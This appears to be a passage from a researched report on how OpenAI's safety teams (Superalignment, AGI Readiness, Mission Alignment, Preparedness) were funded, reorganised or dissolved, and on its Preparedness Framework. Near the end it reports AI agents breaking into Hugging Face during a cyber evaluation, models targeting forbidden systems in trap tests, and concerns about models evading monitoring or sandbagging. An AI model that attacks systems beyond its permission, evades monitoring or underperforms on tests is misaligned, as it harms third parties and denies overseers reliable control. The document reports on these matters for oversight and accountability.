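Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it received between 1 and 2 per cent of "the company's compute". This does not necessarily mean that the team got a tenth or less of what it was promised, because the promised 20 per cent was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the 1 to 2 per cent was a share of what the company had while the team existed.

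If OpenAI used its 1,000 units evenly, at 250 a year, a team with 2 per cent would get 5 units in the first year, the amount required under the second meaning in the table. If OpenAI instead used 100 units in the first year and its use rose steeply later, the team would get only 2 units in that first year. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which case is closer to the truth.

Kahn comes closer to the right comparison. All of his roughly half a dozen sources confirmed that the team never got close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. But the team lasted only about ten months of the four years the pledge covered. If OpenAI had spread the compute evenly over those years, it would have given the team only about 4 per cent by then, and the sources' statement would still have been true. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had secured in July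 2023, how much it gave to this work in each quarter, and how it counted old chips against new ones.

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI replied to a letter from U.S. senators asking whether it would honour its 20 per cent commitment and, if not, what percentage was going to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company would continue to uphold the commitment over multiple years, as NDTV reported. Because the letter asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, he did not have to give one. Kwon added that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety work across the company, not just for one team.

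The announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike, on AXRP, described the compute as going to "this effort" and then to the wider effort of aligning superintelligence. But OpenAI also described superintelligence alignment as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, so counting filters and misuse monitoring towards the 20 per cent would change the promise.

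### What the team could not get

OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between reviews. Kahn's sources said that senior executives, including Murati, routinely rejected the Superalignment team's flex requests, and that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals. Neither Murati nor McGrew responded to Kahn's questions.

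A researcher on the team told Farrow and Marantz that most of its compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. According to the passages in Zvi, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If accurate, this is the most damaging detail in the record, because Murati could have told him if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year.

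Most of these accounts come from people on the team's side of the dispute, and some of Kahn's anonymous sources may also have spoken to The New Yorker. Two named insiders broadly support these accounts. Leike wrote of "struggling for compute", and William Saunders (2024), a former team member, told a Senate committee that a struggle for resources preceded the resignations of both leaders and many of the main researchers.

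The pledge was useful to OpenAI whether or not the company delivered the chips. Leike told The New Yorker that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". Alignment researchers could already work at Anthropic instead, and the promise of chips potentially worth more than a billion dollars gave them a reason to stay.

### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. In his farewell post, reproduced by Fortune (2024), he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati. This was hard to reconcile with what he had told the board six months earlier. He founded a company called Safe Superintelligence soon after leaving, and in his 2025 deposition he attributed his departure to "a big new vision", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*.

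Leike resigned the same week and was blunter. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", in posts quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Sutskever's exit was the final straw for Leike, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Leike then joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

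OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. OpenAI said it did this to integrate the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. Days later, OpenAI formed a board committee on safety and security.

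Some of the work continued after the reorganisation. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some former members had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. Papers the team had begun kept appearing that summer, including one on identifying concepts inside GPT-4 that listed Sutskever and Leike among its authors.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, became scientific lead for alignment. He left for Anthropic in August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and was not leaving over a lack of support for it at OpenAI. By then Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeff Wu had also left. Wu was one of the researchers who had stayed after the 2020 departures to help build InstructGPT.

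Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that about 16 were left in August 2024. He included people outside Superalignment, so his 30 can't be compared directly with the team's 25. He had left in April, and his estimate depends on whom he considered an AGI safety researcher. Goldman names enough people who left to make a large loss credible, but outsiders can't check the exact share who left. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems".

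Kokotajlo said that nobody coordinated the exits and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He also said that colleagues who tried to publish research on AGI risks faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what they could publish. If he was right, those who stayed lost some of their ability to warn people outside the company.

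### The price of criticism

In the same month, outsiders learned why former employees had said so little about OpenAI. Kelsey Piper of Vox had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees. She reported, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that it forbade them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms after signing, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For many people, these shares were probably worth millions of dollars.

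Some employees had only a week to decide whether to sign, according to Gizmodo's summary of leaked documents. Kokotajlo refused and said publicly that this had cost him a good deal of money, Neowin reported in *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

Altman apologised within days. In a post reproduced by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". But Gizmodo noted that Altman and Kwon had reportedly signed some of the documents containing such provisions. Altman may have signed them without reading them closely, which would fit both accounts.

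OpenAI later told senators that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms except where both sides had agreed to be bound. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the company with concerns that its agreements might also be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators.

The agreements make the history of this team harder to judge, because a researcher who left in 2023 and kept quiet may have been content or may have been protecting a financial stake. The agreements also weakened one of the few checks that safety staff had, since a resignation puts less pressure on a company if the person leaving can't explain why.

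### Why the team ended

Peter Salib, a law professor, concluded in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He considered whether the team had become obsolete and its leaders were clinging to their jobs, but rejected this because both leaders could easily have moved to prestigious work on making models more capable. He added that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for anyone who feared dangerous AI, so such people would leave only if the company had abandoned safety. That inference is too strong, because Leike could do the same work at Anthropic with access to comparable models. His move shows only that he expected better support there.

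The Decoder described a contrary reading, in which OpenAI's managers cut the team's resources because they had come to think the risk was exaggerated. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that people who share a fear of some great evil grow more extreme, become toxic to their employer and eventually leave. But The Decoder thought the first reading was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's choice of Schulman to succeed Leike, because Schulman expected AGI fairly soon. Murati's reported remark also suggests that executives had doubted the budget from the start, whatever they later thought about the risk.

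The leaders' exit determined when the team ended but does not explain why OpenAI closed it. The company had a co-founder ready to take over the alignment work and could have given him the team as well. The board crisis did more damage because it removed Sutskever from the quarterly argument over chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute problems got worse after the crisis. One disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start, and the lack of any agreed way to calculate the 20 per cent supports that account.

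The team's main weakness was therefore its compute budget. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its secured compute but left it to ask for chips every quarter, from executives who needed the same chips for other work. Sutskever's standing in the company could make up for this while he had it. Without the November 2023 board crisis, the team would probably have lasted longer, but it would still have had to ask for compute. A protected allocation might have let the team survive Sutskever's absence and given Leike less reason to leave.

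Most of this history fits dependence on a leader better than path dependence. The early choice of an in-house team over a prize could have gone the other way, but ten months was too short for it to become hard to reverse. The departures that followed are more likely to have been self-reinforcing, because each one left fewer experienced colleagues for the next alignment researcher to join.

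## AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and the ethics post at OpenAI

Five months after closing Superalignment, OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, a mainly advisory team that asked whether the company and the rest of the world could cope with AGI if OpenAI built it. OpenAI's two other open-ended arrangements were Mission Alignment, a team of about seven that lasted about sixteen months, and an ethics lead who stayed for less than a year.

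### From policy research to AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness and, before that, its predecessor, the Policy Research team. He says his teams' earlier work included starting OpenAI's external red-teaming programme, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults. They also led the work on the first several system cards, which OpenAI publishes with new models to describe their risks and test results.

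News reports have sometimes dated AGI Readiness too early. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, an account of the 2026 trial, says Rosie Campbell joined the "AGI readiness team in 2021". But when Campbell left, she told colleagues that she had arrived in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the API, the paid service through which other companies use OpenAI's models, and had later moved to Brundage's team, which was then called Policy Research. By 2024 she was working there under the name AGI Readiness. So when OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness, it ended a line of policy research that went back to the staged release of GPT-2.

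Brundage's job had shrunk by then, as Meyer reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024). He had once worked on safety testing methods and current governance questions, but he ended up dealing only with a possible superhuman AGI. Meanwhile OpenAI had hired policy staff with political experience, including Anna Makanju, a former national security official in the Obama administration, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative. People in Silicon Valley call it "getting layered" when a growing company brings in senior staff and an early employee's role shrinks. Brundage himself wrote that his managers had trusted him with increasing responsibilities.

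### Why Brundage left

Brundage announced his resignation on 23 October 2024 and gave three reasons, without ranking them. He said he had too little time for research he thought important, and that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish "have become too much". He wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way, when he wrote about AI companies. And he had already told OpenAI's executives and board a good deal about what he thought the company needed to do.

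Brundage also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He thought OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree, and he treated whether the company was on track to be ready in time as a separate and harder question. He still encouraged people to work there. OpenAI offered his next project funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and it would have no right to review what he published. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence.

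Obsolete's *End of an Era* takes a darker view of the resignation. It quotes a commenter who doubted that an adviser on such a fast-moving subject could run out of things to say, and who concluded that OpenAI's executives weren't listening. Obsolete also suggests that Brundage had a reason to hold back, since harsh public criticism would discourage other safety-minded people from joining OpenAI. Brundage's post doesn't directly support either idea. However, it lists Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, among those who commented on drafts, so its mild tone is weak evidence that he was content. His complaint about publishing is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction because it was specific and ran against the general tone. It also fits what Daniel Kokotajlo had said two months earlier about a "chilling effect" on research into AGI risks.

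Meyer speculated that the final straw for Brundage may have been OpenAI moving its economics researchers to its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Until recently, those researchers had worked under Pamela Mishkin on Brundage's team. Brundage reported the move without complaint and did not respond to Meyer's questions.

### Campbell's testimony

The remaining members of AGI Readiness moved to different teams. Campbell looked for a way to continue but found none. She told colleagues she was glad OpenAI had supported "slightly weird" policy research, on topics such as digital sentience and the governance of AI agents. But she could no longer see a place for it at the company. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had commented on Brundage's drafts, also left in late 2024. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside".

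In May 2026 Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. She told the jury that the company had been "very research-focused" when she joined and had become "more like a product-focused organization". According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that OpenAI gave members of the dissolved team the chance to find other jobs in the company. She thought OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did that kind of work.

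In cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took enormous computing power, which OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She also acknowledged that significant funding was probably necessary.

These answers help explain why OpenAI became a commercial company much more than why it closed her team. Superalignment had competed with product groups for chips, but policy researchers mostly need salaries and someone willing to consider their work.

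Campbell testified for one side, and the court report gets at least one detail wrong. According to the report, she learned at the end of 2024 that both AGI Readiness and Superalignment would close, but Superalignment had already closed in May. Her central complaint is more reliable than the dates because she had made it to her colleagues well over a year before the trial.

### What Mission Alignment was for

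Brundage arranged for some of his team's projects to go to Joshua Achiam, who was building a team called Mission Alignment. Altman had announced the team on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati said she was leaving. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees elsewhere. Data Phoenix puts the number at six or seven.

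The name "Mission Alignment" caused confusion. Gizmodo wrote that the team "seems to have been the successor" to Superalignment. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, described the team's purpose as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". That describes alignment research, which OpenAI had other people to do. *Hello World*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, refers to dedicated research teams for alignment and safety and advertises jobs on two of them, Alignment and Safety Systems. Gizmodo's own article, from July 2026, mentions a vice president, Mia Glaese, who was head of alignment five months after Mission Alignment closed.

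Achiam's team was concerned with OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. His official biography, printed with OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), describes him as helping the company with "defining and evangelizing the mission". In the talk, he said he had worked on the effects of AI on international security, ways for philanthropies to use AI, and new classes of risk that current safety frameworks might miss. Only the last is close to a safety team's work, and he spoke of thinking about such risks but did not mention testing models.

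Achiam began as a technical safety researcher but moved in this direction as he gradually concluded that some safety questions have no algorithmic answer, because society has to decide which risks it will accept. Data Phoenix adds that his team was supposed to ensure that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with the mission. This role was potentially a form of oversight, but a team of seven could do little unless executives chose to listen.

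OpenAI called the closure a "routine reorganisation", according to Business Today (2026), and said the members had moved to similar work elsewhere in the company. The explanation is plausible for such a small team, but outsiders can't test it without knowing which teams the members joined and whether anyone there took over comparing the company's conduct with its mission.

Achiam became chief futurist, with one colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam wrote that he would study "how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". He planned to publish an essay about every two weeks. He also co-wrote a paper on international security, arguing that the wide range of plausible forecasts about AI is itself a danger because it gives governments more room to miscalculate. He still intended to speak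 up for the public interest in internal discussions, but most of the new job was explaining AI's effects to people outside OpenAI.

On 8 July 2026, Achiam announced that he would leave on the 24th, after less than six months in the post. *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (Qin, 2026) reports that he gave no particular reason, except that he had thought about it for a long time. He added that people could now work for the mission from outside the frontier labs, which is similar to what Brundage said in 2024. OpenAI had not named a successor.

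### The ethics lead

Chloé Bakalar left the same month, without a public announcement. She had been chief ethicist at Meta before OpenAI hired her as AI ethics lead in August 2025. She worked on ethical approaches to model development, how people relate to AI, and the debate about machine consciousness. A person familiar with her role told the Financial Times that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement (*OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*).

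OpenAI's spokesperson answered that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams build ethical considerations into the models. Bakalar had similarly said at a recent conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should have a single person as its "moral centre".

But she said this while she held the job. An ethicist can want every engineer to think about ethics and still be useful as the person who notices when they don't. Without an ethicist, a researcher has to raise awkward questions on top of their ordinary work, and may have no time set aside for it.

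Turnover was also high in other senior posts. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Bakalar and Achiam alongside the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, who all left as OpenAI prepared to go public. OpenAI can release a model without an ethicist, but as a company that sells software it has to have someone in charge of sales, and it had a new chief revenue officer lined up when the old one left.

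### Advice that no launch depended on

The same difference helps explain why AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment were easy to dissolve. If a rule requires a safety test before each release, a company that removes its testers must replace them or visibly break the rule. But no release required advice on whether society was ready, so executives could ignore that advice, or stop asking for it, without missing a deadline.

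Brundage's teams created outside red-teaming and system cards, which later became part of launches. OpenAI would have found the group harder to do without if it had kept control of these tasks. But by 2024 Brundage was no longer responsible for near-term safety, and his remaining work was long-range research that nobody needed by a particular date.

A required task does not guarantee that the team doing it survives. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (OECD, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dissolved Preparedness, which tested models for catastrophic risks, in August 2026. OpenAI had to assign the team's duties to other groups, so the requirement protected the work more than the team. Open-ended advice had no such protection. Some of Brundage's projects went to Achiam's team of seven, which was replaced by an office of two, whose head then resigned.

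A more benign reading is partly convincing. Two days before Achiam announced his exit, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, started work as head of a new OpenAI team called Strategic Futures. Ball's *That Untravell'd World*, published in Hyperdimensional, says the team's subjects include catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves and effects on the labour market. He also told Axios that he would work on the company's internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Most of this work would have been familiar to Brundage's old team. Kwon welcomed the prospect of disagreement and said Ball would "pressure-test and shape our thinking". The team also has a blog on which authors speak only for themselves, as Ball (2026) explains in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, and this may ease the kind of publishing limits that Brundage found too tight.

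Some of the work also moved outside OpenAI. Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for independent audits of AI companies, and Campbell joined Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Brundage had argued that working outside a company is more often the better choice for policy research than for safety and security work. An outsider can publish criticism that an employee would have to clear with a manager. But Brundage expected to lose access to some information about the newest systems, and he gave up a job that let him advise the board directly.

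In his farewell post, Brundage warned employees that their conduct "may create positive or negative path dependencies" in OpenAI's culture, which matters more at AI companies because regulation settles so few of their decisions. The history of these teams gives only limited support for his warning. Obsolete found that, of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers he co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, only five were still at the company in October 2024. That is a heavy loss of experience, though Obsolete concedes that five years is a very long time at a start-up and that it may have counted some people twice.

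Ball, a frequent public critic of the AI industry, said he was "thrilled" to take the next post, which suggests that repeated closures had not made such posts look like dead ends. Although OpenAI can evidently recreate an advisory team whenever it wants, it cannot as easily replace Brundage's six years there or the standing with the board that came with them. Ball's team reports to Kwon, who may decide whether its advice goes any further.

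## OpenAI's Preparedness team and the decision to release a model

Someone has to judge whether each new OpenAI model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI first shared that job with Microsoft, then built a team called Preparedness to do the testing, and has since divided the work by subject. It has had written rules for this judgement since December 2023.

### The joint board and the test in India

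OpenAI and Microsoft set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, according to a paper that Microsoft wrote for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Their staff then prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done to reduce them. Microsoft wrote that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this review.

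Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, said that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. In a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald, he gave the example of a new version of the Bing search engine that Microsoft began quietly testing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after learning that Bing was behaving strangely towards users.

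A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied at the time that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Some confusion was possible, because Microsoft had told Semafor in 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". But Microsoft later confirmed that the 2022 test had used GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation. Farrow and Marantz also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test.

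Kokotajlo was right about the model, though he is the only source for his claim that the board did nothing afterward. The board could review only what the two companies brought to it, and Microsoft, which ran the search engine, could start a test without asking.

At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo asked an expert on nonprofits to assume this was true, and the expert answered that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Because the expert was only asked to assume the claim, the exchange is weak evidence for it.

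### The framework of December 2023

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 and put Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, in charge. On 18 December, it published the team's rules. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered catastrophic risk, which it defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people.

The team had to track four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each had four levels. In cybersecurity, a medium model might more than double skilled attackers' speed at key tasks. A high model could develop valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. A critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws across all software, or devise and execute a new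 kind of attack given only a goal.

Testers scored each model twice, first without safeguards and then with them. For the first score, they used tailored prompts and extra training to find the most dangerous things the model could do. OpenAI could release a model only if its second score was medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI could therefore keep developing, but not release, a model that scored critical on biological weapons without safeguards and high with them. It also promised to repeat the tests during training, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) more than doubled.

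The Preparedness team ran the tests and sent a monthly report to the executives, the board of directors and a new Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. The advisory group weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. The chief executive, or someone he chose, made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

The advisory group had no veto. OpenAI stated that executives could decide without it and that it could not "filibuster". The executives also appointed its members and its chair, who made the group's final decisions. The testers' best protection was probably the monthly report, because the directors received bad news through it without having to ask.

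The first big test of these rules was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. According to the Sun Journal, OpenAI compressed the evaluations into one week. An OpenAI representative replied that the Preparedness team had the full support of top executives. A week may be enough to run automated tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

### What changed in April 2025

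OpenAI replaced the rules on 15 April 2025 with the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk of medium or lower with safeguards on | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
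| If a model is Critical | No further development unless safeguards bring it down to high | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, among other times | At checkpoints OpenAI selects, if it sees a severe risk |
| Who runs the tests | The Preparedness team | No team named |

The condition for release changed most. Under the old rule, testers ran the same dangerous-capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place and used the results to assign a risk level. OpenAI now called that approach flawed, reasonably, because a model that refuses test questions may still answer a determined attacker. Under the new rule, staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, and the advisory group judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The new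 process addresses the right question, but an outsider can check a score against a limit more easily than a judgement that safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not meet the new definition of severe harm, and left it to product rules and investigations of misuse. It moved nuclear risks to a list for further research. It allowed itself to relax a safeguard if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that it said so publicly and remained more careful than the rival. Steven Adler, the former safety researcher, was "overall happy" to see an update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He pointed to the company's abandoned promise to test models that had been given extra training in dangerous subjects.

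Some of the changes were stricter. To count as Critical in cybersecurity, a model previously had to break all software. After the change, it only had to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", a threshold it would reach sooner.

The new version also assigned no duties to the Preparedness team by name, so OpenAI could dissolve the team without violating its own rules. Only two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had described the team as responsible for identifying, forecasting and quantifying catastrophic risks. The advisory group now oversaw the framework together with "the safety organization leader". OpenAI also dropped the monthly report to the board and the requirement that executives consult the board when choosing the group's members.

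### Three heads and a gap

| Period | Head of Preparedness | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He joined a team building healthcare applications |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody publicly named | The Safety Advisory Group handled governance |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic | He moved to work on self-improving AI |

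OpenAI did not announce either of the first two departures. Candela's became public when he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become "an intern" three weeks earlier. Obsolete reported this in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* on the day the second framework came out. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry's removal was especially alarming because he had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

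OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for about two months and decided which safeguards a model needed. The spokesperson also said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, with some measuring capabilities and others working on safeguards. The work was therefore already divided more than a year before anyone reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team.

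The post had no publicly named occupant for about ten months, longer than any of the three heads held it. OpenAI still applied the framework during that time. In July 2025 it rated ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, as High for biological risk. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was treating every new model as though it might reach High in cybersecurity as well. Its best model's score on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

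A launch needed a Capabilities Report whether or not Preparedness had a head, so someone wrote one even when the team had no head. Superalignment, by contrast, lost its influence over computing budgets when Sutskever stopped coming to work. But it is hard to tell from the published ratings how thorough the testing was. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days, a description the company called unfair. Another former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so closely held that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

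### Disbanded or divided?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team's duties had gone to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" (CTech, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*).

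OpenAI then denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said on 18 August, in a statement that The Next Web added above its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

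The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including that the work continues and that senior people divide it by subject. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI with a narrower job, and the company's statement mentions no head of Preparedness between the three leaders and Jain. The accounts differ on whether three subject leads who share a boss are still a team. OpenAI can reasonably say they are, but as this report uses the terms, Preparedness is no longer a separate team with its own head.

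The three subjects match the three categories that OpenAI has tracked since April 2025, so the company seems to have organised its staff to fit the document. That makes it clear who should test for a biological threat, but it is less clear who handles dangers that cross the categories. In 2025 OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get round its monitoring and undermine its ability to track every other risk. It also listed sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, as a subject for research. Sandbagging could spoil all three leaders' results, but OpenAI's statement doesn't assign it to any of them.

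The Next Web also gives the best argument for the new arrangement, which is that a central risk team's warnings can be filed and ignored. Otherwise, the arrangement has the usual strengths and weaknesses of embedded safety staff, and how much the weaknesses matter depends on Jain's standing.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On the night of 6 August, about a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had Critical cyber capability under the framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios first reported the news in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber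 capabilities* (2026).

Another part of the slowdown was a response to a security breach in July, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, added that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that many tasks involving Astra, which had taken no part in the attack, had not resumed.

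According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August and formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws, all disclosed that summer, in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

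In the same post, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face attack. Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted forbidden systems in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

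### How far OpenAI kept to the framework

The framework clearly influenced these decisions. OpenAI used the framework's definition of Critical, announced an unwelcome result within a day and held back work on a valuable model. But the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI halted only the work that did not meet its new controls. OpenAI could answer that Astra had no formal Critical rating until September, and that the new controls were the standard the framework required.

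That answer is harder to give for another commitment, OpenAI's 2025 statement that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Eleven days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI was still promising to "evolve" the document, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the rewrite as only just under way. OpenAI therefore probably already had a Critical model while it was still working out what such a model required.

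The 2023 Preparedness Framework describes a similar case, in which the Preparedness team forecasts that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, and OpenAI stops training it until the safeguards are ready. In 2026 the finding came from a few days of tests on a model that already existed. OpenAI may have made forecasts that it did not publish, but the monthly report meant to contain them no longer existed, and no launch depended on them.

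It is also unclear who made the August decision. Under the framework, the advisory group should have reviewed the evidence and sent a recommendation to Altman or his delegate. OpenAI does not mention the group in any of its three posts about Astra.

The August 2026 reorganisation is weak evidence on whether the rules can outlast the team, because nobody appears to have lost a job and the people who knew how to run the tests were still at OpenAI a week later. The ten months without a named head are better evidence, and suggest that the release procedure can survive the loss of a leader. The procedure also has support from outside the team. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and applied parts of it in a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, so abandoning the framework would now mean rewriting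 that document too.

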